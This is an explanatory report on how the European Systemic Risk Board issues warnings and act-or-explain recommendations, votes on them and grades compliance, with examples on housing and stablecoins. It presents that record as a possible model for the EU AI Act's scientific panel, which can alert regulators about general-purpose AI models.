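# European Systemic Risk Board warnings and act-or-explain recommendations as a model for expert alerts about AI models

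## What the European Systemic Risk Board is and why it relies on warnings

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that monitors the financial system as a whole. It is based in Frankfurt and began work in 2011, and most of its board's voting members are central bankers. It cannot fine a bank, write a rule or order a government to act, so it relies mainly on two kinds of formal message to public authorities. In a warning, the ESRB notifies the addressee (the body that formally receives the message) of a significant systemic risk. In a recommendation, it requests particular remedies by a particular date, and the addressee must then act or explain why it has not.

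Warnings like these are easy to send, and a busy finance ministry can easily ignore them. The ESRB has issued them for well over a decade, many of them publicly, so anyone can check what the recipients did next. Its record can therefore help show what makes a non-binding expert warning effective. This is now a practical question for artificial intelligence, because the EU has given a panel of scientists the power to raise alerts about AI models. Like the ESRB, the panel can't order anyone to act.

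### Systemic risk and macroprudential policy

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy (the part that makes things and employs people).

For example, suppose a country is in a mortgage boom. It has ten banks, each of which lends home buyers up to 80% of the price of a house, and prices have been rising for years. An inspector could visit any one of these banks and rightly find little wrong at current prices, because few borrowers have stopped paying, and when one does, the bank sells the house for more than the debt. But all ten banks are relying on the same house prices, which are high partly because the banks are lending so freely. Now suppose prices fall by 30%. For every €100 that a recent buyer paid, the house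 is worth €70 and the debt is still close to €80. Banks that lose money on failed loans become more cautious about lending, so fewer people can buy, prices fall further, and the losses spread to other banks. Indebted households also cut their spending, which leads to job losses and more failed loans.

Housing busts often cause banking crises, according to the ESRB's *Review of the EU Macroprudential Framework for the Banking Sector* (2022), and the recessions that follow tend to be unusually deep and long. Bank loans also make up over 90% of European households' borrowing, according to figures in the *European Systemic Risk Board’s response to the European Commission’s targeted consultation* (2026).

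Microprudential supervision checks that each bank is sound. Macroprudential policy is the set of rules meant to keep the whole system stable. In the example, that would mean slowing the boom, or making banks and borrowers sturdier, before prices fall. Such rules immediately hurt identifiable people, such as the young couple whose loan application fails. The benefit, a crisis that does not happen, comes years later, if at all. The ESRB calls the resulting reluctance to act "inaction bias", and it is the main obstacle that a warning to a national authority has to overcome.

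### Warnings before the financial crisis

The ESRB's designers were responding to a failure to act on concerns raised before the 2008 financial crisis. In autumn 2008, during the worst financial crisis since 1929, the European Commission (the EU's executive) asked a group of eight experts how Europe should repair its financial supervision. The group was chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In their February 2009 report, de Larosière, Balcerowicz and colleagues found that supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to the risks that many firms shared. More relevant here, they also found that there had been plenty of comment before the crisis about economic imbalances and about how little investors were charging for taking risks, but no procedure existed to turn such comment into action.

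The IIEA, a research institute in Dublin, lists the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements, the European Central Bank (ECB) and a committee of central bankers from the Group of Ten countries among those who issued risk warnings before the crisis. Supervisors did not take adequate account of these warnings in their work.

De Larosière and colleagues also reported that EU supervisors had failed to spot how heavily some European institutions had invested, often through off-balance-sheet vehicles, in complex products that later became impossible to sell. So people knew in general that risk was building up, but not where the losses would fall. A supervisor can agree with a general warning and still see no immediate reason to act.

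The group proposed a fairly tough remedy. A European Systemic Risk Council, chaired by the president of the ECB, would rank risks and issue warnings, and follow-up would be mandatory. The council would review how national supervisors responded. If it found a response inadequate, it would talk to the supervisor and then inform the chair of the Economic and Financial Committee, a body of senior officials from finance ministries and central banks, with a view to further action against that supervisor. The group also wanted a fixed date for checking whether the measures had worked, since a supervisor can carry out an agreed measure fully without reducing the risk.

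### Why the ESRB has no binding powers

The Commission took up the idea and published draft laws in September 2009, by which time the council was called a board. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2009) compared three ways of following up a warning or recommendation. The ESRB could act as a pure adviser, whom addressees were free to ignore. It could issue binding instructions with a deadline. Or addressees could choose between complying and explaining, an arrangement later called "act or explain".

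The officials rejected pure advice because they expected addressees to ignore it. They opposed binding instructions because warnings would be uncertain. Nobody has a numerical target for systemic risk, as some central banks do for inflation, so every warning will contain some guesswork and opinion. Yet early action usually costs less and is more likely to work than action delayed until the risk is certain. Requiring addressees to respond, but letting them choose how, seemed like a way to get early action without forcing a country to follow a mistaken instruction. The officials also feared that binding instructions would end up in court.

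Officials gave binding instructions and "comply or explain" the same mark for effectiveness, and scored the binding option lower only on efficiency and on coherence with other EU policy. These scores were judgements about a body that, as the Commission itself stressed, had no precedent. Nobody had data showing that "comply or explain" would work as well as binding instructions.

EU law also favoured warnings over binding powers. Ferran and Alexander (2011), in *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?*, point to case law that bars EU agencies from taking binding decisions that require political discretion, arbitration between conflicting public interests or complex economic assessments. Deciding whether a country's mortgage market is overheating arguably involves all three. Because the ESRB can only warn and recommend, Ferran and Alexander thought it stayed just within these limits. The ESRB also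 lacks legal personality, the status that lets an organisation hold rights and duties in its own name, and the European Commission held that a body without it could not have binding powers. Ferran and Alexander suspected that the ESRB was set up this way partly because the ECB was going to supply its secretariat, and there were technical difficulties about the ECB providing services to a separate legal body.

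The board also relies on warnings for political reasons. National governments wanted better supervision but had not agreed to hand over the authority for it. When a bank fails, the rescue may come out of the national budget, and in June 2009 the heads of government insisted that decisions by the EU's new bank, insurance and securities authorities must not impinge on member states' fiscal responsibilities. A board that could order a finance minister to cool the housing market would have intruded much further on national powers.

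Because its instruments are non-binding, the ESRB can also deal freely with any public authority, according to a document on IPEX, the platform where the EU's parliaments exchange papers. This helps because the cause of a risk often lies outside the bank supervisor's control. If a badly designed tax policy is inflating house prices, for example, it is more useful to warn the government than the bank supervisor.

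The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2009)499* (2009) describes the ESRB as a "reputational" body, whose senior membership and good analysis would give it the moral authority to make others listen. Several of the authorities that would receive its recommendations also sit on its board. The Commission saw this problem and relied on a duty of impartiality and on withholding votes from national supervisors, but board members may still have to criticise the institutions of colleagues they will meet again next quarter.

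The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted the founding law in November 2010. It was milder in one respect than the 2009 report from de Larosière's group, which had wanted mandatory follow-up for warnings. Under the law, the duty to act or explain applies only to recommendations, so the recipient of a warning issued without one does not have to reply.

A committee of the British House of Commons had already raised the possibility that the ESRB would be a "toothless talking shop". Ferran and Alexander, whose research the ECB sponsored, were more hopeful. They argued that international finance runs largely on standards that no court enforces, and that countries often follow them because the IMF and others publish assessments of who does. They conceded that this pressure works poorly on powerful countries that are unlikely to need the IMF's money. That weakens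 their case for the ESRB, which has no money to lend.

### Mortgage terms and national control

Much of the ESRB's record concerns housing and uses some specialized terms. Suppose a household buys a flat for €300,000. It pays €60,000 from savings and borrows the other €240,000 over 25 years at 3.5% interest, so its repayments are about €1,200 a month. Its income after tax is €4,000 a month, or €48,000 a year.

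| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value | €240,000 ÷ €300,000 | 80% |
| Loan-to-income | €240,000 ÷ €48,000 | 5 |
| Debt service relative to income | €1,200 ÷ €4,000 | 30% |

Countries differ in the details, such as whether they count income before or after tax. The three measures capture different risks. Loan-to-value shows how far prices can fall before the flat no longer covers the debt. If the price drops by 25%, to €225,000, this household owes €15,000 more than the flat would sell for. The two income measures show how likely the household is to keep paying. If the loan has a variable rate and interest rises to 5.5% soon after the purchase, the monthly payment increases to about €1,470, or 37% of income, even though the flat's price has not changed.

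Borrower-based measures are legal limits on ratios like these. With a loan-to-value cap of 70%, the household could borrow at most €210,000, and the flat would still be worth more than the loan after the same 25% fall. But the household would need €90,000 in savings instead of €60,000. Many first-time buyers do not have the extra €30,000, so ministers hesitate to impose these limits.

Capital buffers apply to the bank rather than the borrower. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, and it absorbs losses first. A bank that funds €100 of loans with €8 of capital and €92 of deposits and other debt can lose €8 before its creditors are in danger. A buffer might require it to hold another €2 of capital. (Real requirements weight each loan by its risk.) Authorities can raise some buffers in a boom and release them in a slump, so that banks can take losses without cutting off new lending.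 The ESRB regards the two tools as complements because a buffer doesn't directly help a household that has borrowed too much.

National authorities hold most of these tools. EU banking law has included a common set of macroprudential instruments only since January 2014, three years after the ESRB started work, and even these are mainly under national control (ECB, 2018). Borrower-based measures rest on national law. At a discussion summarised by Eurofi (2025), a think tank on financial regulation, a central bank official described them as more intrusive than the other instruments. Even so, *A decade of borrower-based measures in the banking union* (Durante, Rusnák and Tereanu, 2025) reports that their adoption rose significantly over ten years in the countries whose banks come under common European supervision.

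National powers remain uneven. In 2022 the ESRB found that Greece and Poland had no legal framework for binding borrower-based measures, and that six more countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had an insufficient set of binding tools. It proposed a common minimum in EU law, but wanted national authorities to decide when to apply the measures and how strict to make them. It also made the proposal conditional on the ECB having no power to tighten them further. The ESRB would go no further than this after a decade of experience, so binding orders on mortgages were hardly a realistic option in 2010.

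### AI models with systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" has a second meaning in EU law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable of the models that can do many different tasks, and their providers have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Here the risk is large-scale damage to health, safety, security or society, whether or not the financial system is involved. Under the Act as adopted, a model is presumed to belong to the class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This rule is attractive because developers can count operations fairly easily and can often estimate the total before training starts. But the count is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. A developer who has better methods or data, or who trains a small model on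 the output of a large one, may reach worrying abilities well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as belonging to the class, but someone has to notice the model first. This is one reason the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission then decides what to do.

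## How a warning and a recommendation are made in law

The European Parliament and Council set out the procedure for warnings and recommendations in the ESRB's founding law, Regulation 1092/2010, which they have since amended twice. A recommendation might ask for a new law, a mortgage limit or better data.

Article 17 of the Regulation requires the addressee of a recommendation to report what it has done and "substantiate any inaction". This duty to act or explain does not cover warnings, but Article 3 requires the ESRB to monitor the follow-up to warnings as well as recommendations, even if the recipient of a warning never replies. The 2010 preamble makes it easy to assume that warnings carry the same duty, because it refers to monitoring "compliance" with both, based on reports from addressees.

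| | Warning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A significant systemic risk exists | Remedial action, with a timeline |
| Vote needed to adopt it | More than half of the voting members present | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Vote needed to publish it | Two-thirds of the votes cast | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Duty to reply | None | Report action and justify any inaction |

The Regulation has no numerical test for a "significant" risk, so the ESRB must judge this itself. When the ESRB identifies such a risk, Article 16 requires it to issue a warning and, "where appropriate", a recommendation. In practice the ESRB has also issued recommendations without a public warning, including its first, a 2011 recommendation on foreign-currency loans.

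### Who votes

The General Board, which meets at least four times a year, decides whether to issue a warning or recommendation. It has 37 voting members, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a report by four senior members of the organisation. Each of the 27 EU countries has one vote, normally cast by the governor of its central bank. The president and vice-president of the ECB also have one vote each. The other eight voting members are a Commission representative, the chairs of the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, and four leaders of the ESRB's advisory committees. The ECB's president chairs the board. Lawmakers first granted this role for five years and made it permanent in 2019.

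A governor may therefore vote on a recommendation to their own central bank, or to a government whose finance minister they meet every month. This could make governors protective of their own countries. It could also lead some to favour a recommendation, if they have been privately urging a reluctant government to limit mortgages and want outside support.

Article 7 requires members to act impartially and solely in the interest of the EU as a whole. They must not take instructions from any government, and governments must not try to influence them. No member may have a job in the financial industry or, since 2019, in a national government. But the Regulation does not require governors to abstain from votes on their own country.

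Outsiders can't easily check whether members follow these rules. Board meetings are confidential, and any account the board publishes must not identify individual members. This secrecy may help a governor support criticism of their own government, but it also protects a governor who opposes such criticism for the wrong reasons. The ESRB relies on its permanent staff, the Secretariat, to counteract national bias, and on majority voting to prevent any single country from blocking a warning or recommendation.

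With all 37 members present and voting, a warning needs 19 votes and a recommendation needs 25. Thirteen opponents can block a recommendation but not a warning. All votes have equal weight, so Malta's counts as much as Germany's. The 27 national members can pass either without the support of any EU body.

On a literal reading of Article 10, abstentions can block a warning but not a recommendation, which is odd because a recommendation is the stronger message. If 30 members attend and 14 vote in favour, 6 vote against and 10 abstain, a warning would fail because 14 is less than half of the members present. A recommendation would pass with 70% of the votes cast.

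### Who can receive a message

In 2010 the possible addressees were mainly the EU as a whole, its member states, the three EU agencies and national supervisors. The 2019 amendment added national authorities in charge of macroprudential policy, the ECB as a bank supervisor, and the authorities that deal with failing banks. The ESRB can also address recommendations on EU legislation to the Commission.

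All of these are public bodies. Article 16 introduces the list with "in particular", so the ESRB might be able to write to a private company too, but only the listed bodies have a duty to reply. If a bank or fund is causing the risk, the ESRB has to work through the authority that supervises it or the lawmakers who write its rules.

The ESRB also has to send each warning or recommendation, in confidence, to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the three agencies. Even if the board never publishes a warning about a country's housing market, that country's government knows that the other governments have it too.

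### What happens after the deadline

The addressee of a recommendation replies to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB. ESRB staff then check the reply against criteria written for that recommendation, and the General Board makes the final assessment. If the board decides that the addressee has not followed the recommendation or adequately justified its inaction, it informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU agencies in confidence. The 2010 preamble did not list the Parliament among those to be informed, but lawmakers added the Parliament in 2019.

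If the recommendation is public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to a hearing to present the board's decision. The addressee may ask to take part, but Article 17 does not require it to attend, even if it has ignored the recommendation.

The procedure ends there, with no fine or stronger instruction. The ESRB says that by December 2024 it had assessed only one jurisdiction as non-compliant, so these last steps have barely been tested.

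### Why a recommendation does not bind anyone

Recommendations have no binding force under the EU treaties, so a government that rejects one from the ESRB breaks no law. Addressees must still reply, because the duty to do so is part of a regulation, and regulations are binding. In principle the Commission could take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to reply, although the Regulation itself contains no penalty.

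The lack of binding force also helped justify creating the ESRB. The European Parliament and Council based the Regulation on their power to harmonise the EU's internal market. In the preamble, they cite a 2006 judgment in which the Court of Justice allowed them to use this power to set up a body that supports harmonisation through non-binding measures. The United Kingdom had brought that case over an EU agency for network security.

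An addressee normally can't ask the EU courts to annul a recommendation. The treaties exclude recommendations from this kind of lawsuit, and the Court of Justice confirmed the exclusion in 2018, when Belgium tried to overturn a Commission recommendation on online gambling. The Court left an exception for a measure that is called a recommendation but in substance imposes obligations. An ESRB finding that a reply is inadequate is probably also beyond challenge, since it does not order the addressee to do anything.

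A recommendation can still end up in court indirectly. If a national authority follows one and caps mortgage lending, the cap is binding, so a bank can contest it before a national judge, who may then ask the Court of Justice whether the recommendation behind it was valid. In 2021 the Court accepted this route for non-binding guidelines from the EU's banking agency, and the same reasoning should apply to ESRB recommendations. Under a 1989 judgment, national judges must also take EU recommendations into account when interpreting related law.

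### Emergency warnings and colour codes

One type of ESRB warning can lead to binding orders. If the ESRB determines that an emergency may arise in the financial system, it sends a confidential warning with its assessment directly to the Council, whose ministers consider whether to declare an emergency. If they declare one, the three EU agencies can order national supervisors to act. Because these warnings are confidential, the public cannot know how often the ESRB has sent one.

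Article 16 also requires the ESRB to develop a colour-coded scale of risk levels and, where appropriate, to indicate in each warning or recommendation which level applies. A colour could help a busy recipient tell an urgent message from a routine one. The ESRB uses colours in its general risk assessments. In its March 2026 assessment, it marked severe systemic risks in red, elevated ones in orange and other systemic risks in yellow, and it rated a sharp fall in financial markets as severe (ESRB, 2026).

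The ESRB seems to have made little use of the colours in its formal messages. Its 2025 recommendation on stablecoins, for example, assigns no colour to the risk, although the ESRB considered it urgent.

### From vote to deadline: the stablecoin recommendation

The stablecoin recommendation is a good test of the procedure because it was addressed mainly to the Commission, which has a vote on the board. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. The issuer holds reserves, such as cash, so that it can buy tokens back. In some schemes, a company in the EU and a company outside it issue interchangeable tokens, and each holds part of the reserves under its own country's law.

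Suppose such a group has issued 100 million one-dollar tokens, 20 million through its EU company and 80 million through its American one, and each company holds matching reserves. In a panic, both European and American holders may prefer to redeem in the EU, where the rules favour them more. If they present 30 million tokens to the EU company, it has only $20 million and urgently needs another $10 million from the American company. But the American authorities may want to keep the money in the US during a crisis. The EU company could then fail, and the banks that hold its reserves could lose deposits very quickly.

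The General Board adopted the ESRB's *Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (2025) on 25 September 2025. It has ten parts, A to J. In part A, the board asked the Commission to treat these schemes as not permitted under MiCAR, the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, which does not mention them explicitly. If the Commission disagreed, the board asked it to at least provide safeguards. Most of the other parts describe what these could be. For example, the Commission should propose a way to check whether another country's stablecoin rules are as strict as the EU's. In other parts, the board asked the EU's banking and securities agencies to update their guidance, and asked supervisors to collect better data on who holds the tokens and where the reserves are.

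The board must inform the Council before it publishes anything, early enough for ministers to react. For example, Council staff sent the *Draft Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (Council of the European Union, 2025) under embargo on 3 October to a committee of national officials, who were due to discuss it on 8 October. The ESRB (2025) published the recommendation on 20 October, with a longer report on crypto-assets.

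The ESRB set different deadlines for different parts. The Commission had until 31 December 2025, only 72 days after publication, to report on part A. This is demanding but not absurd, since part A asks for a legal interpretation and not a new law. The addressees have until the end of 2026 to report on most other parts, and the two agencies have until the end of 2027 to report on certain work on supervision.

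The Commission was unenthusiastic from the start. The law firm Reed Smith's note *EU third-country stablecoin multi-issuance schemes under MiCAR* concluded from the Commission's press statements in October 2025 that the Commission did not seem to share the ESRB's main concerns. A Commission spokesperson told the Reuters journalist Elizabeth Howcroft that the existing rules were "robust and proportionate". Howcroft also reported that the EU's banking agency, another addressee of the recommendation, was waiting for the Commission to clarify whether the schemes were legal.

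The Commission's formal reply on part A, if it sent one, does not appear to be public. Its position has not visibly changed since. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (May 2026), the Commission wrote that the crypto-asset rules strike "the right balance" on stablecoins, and announced a consultation. According to the news site Ledger Insights, the consultation covered jointly issued stablecoins in some depth and ran until 30 August 2026. The Commission has therefore left the question open without adopting the ESRB's interpretation.

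If the ESRB finds this response inadequate, it can tell the Parliament. But in 2026 the Parliament voted 390 to 86 for a report that would allow joint issuance with safeguards, as described in Ledger Insights' *EU Parliament backs stablecoin multi-issuance, dismissing ban proposal*. This is fairly close to the ESRB's second-best option, but it leaves the board with little political support for its main request. The follow-up procedure depends on the Parliament and the Council caring that an addressee has not complied, and they have no reason to press for a remedy they do not want.

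The case also shows how few people are involved. The Commission has a vote on the board that issued the recommendation. It was the recommendation's main addressee, is one of the four bodies that receive the replies, and can vote when the board assesses them. The heads of the two EU agencies that must reply are also voting members of the board.

### The number issued and the overdue review

The ESRB's *Recommendations* page, with entries up to June 2026, lists roughly 30 recommendations and a similar number of amendments. Most of the amendments update one 2015 recommendation, under which countries apply each other's macroprudential measures to their own banks. These updates can make the ESRB look busier than it is. Of the six recommendations the ESRB listed for the year to March 2026, five were amendments of this kind and the sixth was the one on stablecoins.

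The same annual report counts 18 warnings to individual countries about housing, along with eight housing recommendations. The ESRB also published a general warning about the EU financial system in September 2022. The true number of warnings may be higher, because the board can keep them confidential.

The latest amendment to the Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2088* (2025), left these procedures unchanged. It amended several financial laws at once, and its changes for the ESRB mainly concern data. The ESRB must now share information on request with other authorities that are legally entitled to it, and by November 2027 it must report on the legal obstacles that still prevent such sharing.

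A review due from the Commission by 31 December 2024 could have led to a larger reform. Article 20 requires the Commission to report on whether the ESRB's mission or organisation needs to change, and to consider alternative models. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the Commission adopted its first report in August 2014, but lawmakers did not amend the Regulation until December 2019.

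The ESRB's 2024 report, written to prepare for the second review, concluded that the mandate was fit for purpose and that non-binding powers had served the organisation well. This is not very strong evidence, since all four people who wrote it held senior positions in the ESRB. The report did not ask for the power to give orders, but it did ask for automatic access to detailed financial data and for a head of the Secretariat whom the General Board would appoint for five years, renewable once.

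They also thought that other EU laws had given the ESRB too many minor duties. In December 2025 the ESRB (2025) counted about 90 such tasks and proposed ending or reducing its role in about 30, which would free the equivalent of about two full-time staff. The Commission does not appear to have published its own report, almost two years after the deadline, so the rules on voting, addressees and replies have not changed since 2019.

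## What counts as acting and what counts as a good explanation

When a government replies to an ESRB recommendation, the ESRB decides whether it has done enough, or whether its reasons for doing nothing are good ones. The *Handbook on the assessment of compliance with ESRB recommendations* (ESRB, 2016) explains how. The 2016 edition is still in use, and the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026), which covers preparations for cyberattacks on the financial system, follows it.

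The ESRB relies on peer pressure and publishing the grades to get addressees to comply. A bad grade is the closest thing it has to a penalty, so it matters how the assessors decide to give one.

### Peers as assessors

For each assessment, the ESRB sets up a small team of staff from its member institutions, mainly central banks and supervisors. The ESRB's Advisory Technical Committee, which includes senior staff from those institutions, appoints the chair and approves the members. The 2026 cyber team had four assessors, one each from Germany's central bank, Germany's financial supervisor, and the central banks of France and Ireland. Three people from the ESRB's Secretariat supported them.

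Ideally, some of the assessors helped draft the recommendation, because they know what it was supposed to achieve, which helps when a reply is ambiguous. But they may also want their own recommendation to look like a success.

Assessors may not grade their own country or employer, and at least two of them must look at each addressee. These rules still leave some awkward situations. Five assessors worked on the ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (2023), on commercial property data. One came from the European Commission, and one of the addressees was Eurostat, the Commission's statistics office. According to the ESRB, no assessor graded their own authority, which left the other four to grade a colleague's institution.

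The assessors work mainly from the addressee's own account of its actions, although they may use other information. If they provisionally give a grade of "partially compliant" or worse, the addressee can explain further, and they may change the grade. This protects addressees from misunderstandings, but it mostly corrects grades that are too low, because an addressee whose draft grade is too generous has no reason to complain.

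The team then sends its report to the Advisory Technical Committee for comments and to the General Board for approval. An addressee that still disagrees can ask the ESRB to attach an annex recording its objection.

Assessing compliance takes time. The Commission replied in December 2023 to a recommendation on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw their money quickly. The General Board approved the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2025) on that reply almost 13 months later. In May 2020, during the COVID-19 crisis, the ESRB issued a recommendation about debt moratoria, which let borrowers postpone payments. It did not apply the handbook's method to that recommendation because it needed a swift overview (ESRB, 2021).

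### Seven grades

The handbook has five grades for action and two for inaction, each with a numerical value.

| Grade | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | The addressee meets all the requirements | 1 |
| Largely compliant | Only negligible requirements remain | 0.75 |
| Partially compliant | The addressee meets the most important requirements, but with some deficiencies | 0.5 |
| Materially non-compliant | The addressee meets the requirements only to a limited degree, which leaves a significant deficiency | 0.25 |
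| Non-compliant | The addressee meets almost none of the requirements, even if it has taken some steps | 0 |
| Sufficiently explained | The addressee did not act, but gave a complete and well-reasoned explanation | 1 |
| Insufficiently explained | The addressee did not act, and its explanation does not justify this | 0 |

These definitions are too general to apply directly. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a missing mortgage limit is "negligible". The team therefore normally writes implementation standards, which spell out what earns each grade for each part of the recommendation.

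For example, in 2019 the ESRB recommended that Belgium introduce binding borrower-based measures. Under the ESRB's *Implementation standards for country-specific Recommendations* (2023), Belgium would be fully compliant on this point if it had introduced suitable measures that took the state of the economy into account and were hard to evade. It would be only partially compliant if it had introduced measures without first properly assessing the risks, and materially non-compliant if it had assessed the risks but was still deciding what to do. Its inaction would be sufficiently explained if its assessment clearly showed that new measures would be disproportionate at that time.

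So a country that caps mortgages without doing the analysis gets 0.5, while a country that does the analysis and decides against a cap gets 1. This scoring has some merit, because a cap chosen without analysis could keep many people from buying a home and do little about the risky loans.

The timing of the standards is harder to defend. The recommendation itself should contain criteria for compliance, so addressees know roughly what the ESRB expects. But the team refines these into implementation standards only after it has read the replies once. This makes the standards more practical, but the team may also start to treat what addressees managed to do as what the recommendation required.

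The 2026 cyber report is a possible example. The ESRB had asked the EU's three financial agencies to identify and analyse the obstacles to a joint response to cyberattacks. The assessors found the agencies' analysis rather theoretical and could not tell whether it covered every obstacle. They still graded the reply "largely compliant", although the gap seems more than negligible. Under their own standards, that grade was for an analysis that "lacks the extra depth" the agencies could have provided, and the assessors used the same words to criticise the reply.

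The General Board must approve the standards along with the grades, which offers some protection. The money market fund team wrote no standards, because it had only one addressee and the recommendation already contained detailed criteria. It gave one of the ESRB's harshest grades. This is only one case, but it would be worth checking whether criteria fixed in advance generally lead to lower grades.

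Proportionality affects the grades in two ways. First, the assessors consider how serious the risk is in the country concerned, so a country with a mild housing boom can do less than one with a severe boom and still comply. They may also consider what the addressee has the legal power to do. Second, some teams grade proportionality as a separate item. For money market funds, the substance of each measure counted for three quarters of the grade, proportionality for an eighth, and reporting (sending in the forms properly and on time) for the last eighth.

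### From separate grades to one result

Many recommendations have several parts, each with its own sub-recommendations, and the team combines the grades into a weighted average. Ideally the recommendation includes the weights, but if it doesn't, the team sets them after the replies arrive.

The handbook includes a worked example with grades and weights but no subject matter. Suppose it concerns a housing boom, and the ESRB has asked a country for mortgage limits (part A), stronger banks (part B) and better data (part C).

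| Request | Grade | Value | Weight within its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: cap loans relative to property value | Largely compliant | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| A2: cap loans relative to income | Fully compliant | 1 | 1/2 |
| B1: raise the general capital buffer | Partially compliant | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| B2: add a buffer for holiday-home loans | Sufficiently explained | 1 | 1/3 |
| B3: publish the method for setting buffers | Materially non-compliant | 0.25 | 1/3 |
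| C1: collect data on each new mortgage | Largely compliant | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| C2: publish a yearly summary | Fully compliant | 1 | 1/4 |

The average is 0.875 for part A, about 0.58 for part B and about 0.81 for part C. Part A counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each:

0.5 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.81 ≈ 0.79

(The ESRB gets 0.78 because it rounds along the way.) The team then turns the number back into a grade. In the handbook, scores from 0.9 upwards are fully compliant, those from 0.65 to 0.9 largely compliant and those from 0.4 to 0.65 partially compliant, so this country is largely compliant. If the assessors had rejected its excuse on holiday-home loans, the total would have been 0.70 and the grade would have been the same.

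The cut-offs vary slightly between reports. The 2023 and 2026 teams set the lower limit for "largely compliant" at 0.67, but the money market fund team used 0.65. The handbook also has a gap between "non-compliant", which ends at 0.15, and "materially non-compliant", which begins at 0.158. This is presumably a misprint, but both the 2023 and 2026 teams used 0.158 as the boundary. This will affect hardly any addressee, but it suggests that readers should not take the decimals too seriously.

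### Five excuses

The definition of a sufficient explanation, "complete and well-reasoned", leaves a lot of room for judgement. Some excuses are clearly better than others.

The easiest explanation to accept is that the country does not have the risk. The handbook expressly allows this, and it should, because building a system to monitor a market that barely exists would be wasteful. For example, the ESRB had asked national authorities to monitor investment in commercial property, such as offices and shops. In the 2023 report, 13 of 30 authorities had no monitoring framework for this because such investment was not an important source of finance in their countries, and the assessors accepted the explanation. They also waived penalties for other missing details when authorities reported that these were irrelevant to their markets. But the less an authority measures, the harder it is for others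 to check that the risk is absent. Such an explanation should therefore come with outside evidence where possible, and the ESRB should check it again every few years, because a small market can grow.

A country may also reply that another measure already addresses the risk. The handbook has no specific rule for this, but the assessors are supposed to judge how far the addressee has reduced the risk, so an equally effective substitute should count. It can be hard to establish that a substitute is equally effective. Suppose the ESRB recommends capping mortgages at five times a household's yearly income, and a country replies that it already caps repayments at 30% of income. For the household in the earlier mortgage example, which borrowed over 25 years, both rules allow a loan of about €240,000. But if banks start to offer 35-year loans, the repayment cap allows about €290,000. The country's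 answer is therefore good only if the country also limits the length of mortgages.

Lack of legal power is a good excuse for only some addressees. The handbook lets assessors take legal powers into account, and it would make no sense to mark down a central bank for failing to impose a limit it has no authority to impose. A government, however, can propose a law. When the ESRB accepts this excuse from a central bank, it should therefore turn to whoever can change the law, because otherwise the risk may keep growing even though every institution has a good explanation.

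The handbook does not cover the case where a government proposes a law and parliament votes it down. A ministry that drafted a sensible bill and argued for it has done what it could, so the reasoning about legal powers should protect it. The ESRB can also avoid the problem by asking for something within the addressee's control. On money market funds, it asked the Commission only to propose changes to EU law, so a later defeat in the European Parliament would not have counted against the Commission.

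When the addressee is a whole country, parliament is part of the addressee, so "parliament refused" describes the inaction without explaining it. Parliament may have had good reasons, which the assessors should consider, or it may simply prefer to live with the risk. An elected parliament is entitled to make that choice, but the ESRB doesn't have to call the explanation sufficient, since a low grade doesn't overrule parliament's decision.

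Bad timing is the most tempting excuse to abuse. The Belgian standards allow it if the country's own analysis supports it, and the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024) on housing in Germany and Austria took account of where each country was in its economic cycle. This is reasonable, because if house prices are already falling, a strict new limit on mortgages can shut out buyers and push prices down further. But a reluctant minister can nearly always object to the timing, saying in a boom that it is too early to be sure there is a problem and in a slump that new limits would make things worse. A country that gives this explanation should state what would have to change before it acts, and the ESRB should return to the matter later. The ESRB did set a second reporting date for Germany and Austria, in June 2025.

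The grading also gives addressees a reason to present a delay as a decision. Under the Belgian standards, an addressee that says it has not decided yet gets 0.25, but one that says it has decided not to act now gets 1 if it provides a good analysis.

Assessors treated Eurostat more favourably in 2023. The ESRB had asked it to propose a law on commercial property statistics and to develop methods for producing them. Eurostat had not yet proposed a law, but the assessors accepted that its preparatory work could lead to a proposal and graded the inaction as sufficiently explained. They graded Eurostat fully compliant overall, but the text and the results table list different grades for the request on methods. The text lists Eurostat as fully compliant on that request, which gives a total of 1. The table lists it as largely compliant, which would give a total of 0.875, just too low for an overall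 grade of fully compliant.

### Full marks for doing nothing

The obvious objection to this system is that an accepted explanation scores as well as full compliance. If the country in the worked example introduced neither of the two mortgage limits but persuaded the assessors that it was right not to, it would do less about household debt, yet its score for part A would rise from 0.875 to 1 and its overall score from 0.79 to 0.85.

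This has also happened in practice. In 2024, Germany and Austria were both rated fully compliant overall, although between them they had not carried out three of the six measures assessed.

Defenders of the system can reply that explaining is meant to be a real alternative to acting. Commission officials chose this arrangement in 2009 because they expected some of the ESRB's messages to be mistaken. If a good explanation earned only half the credit for acting, a country would be marked down for correctly rejecting bad advice, and might introduce a useless measure to protect its grade. The explanation also has to convince people who know the subject, such as central bankers who have set capital buffers at home and are hard to mislead about why another country can't.

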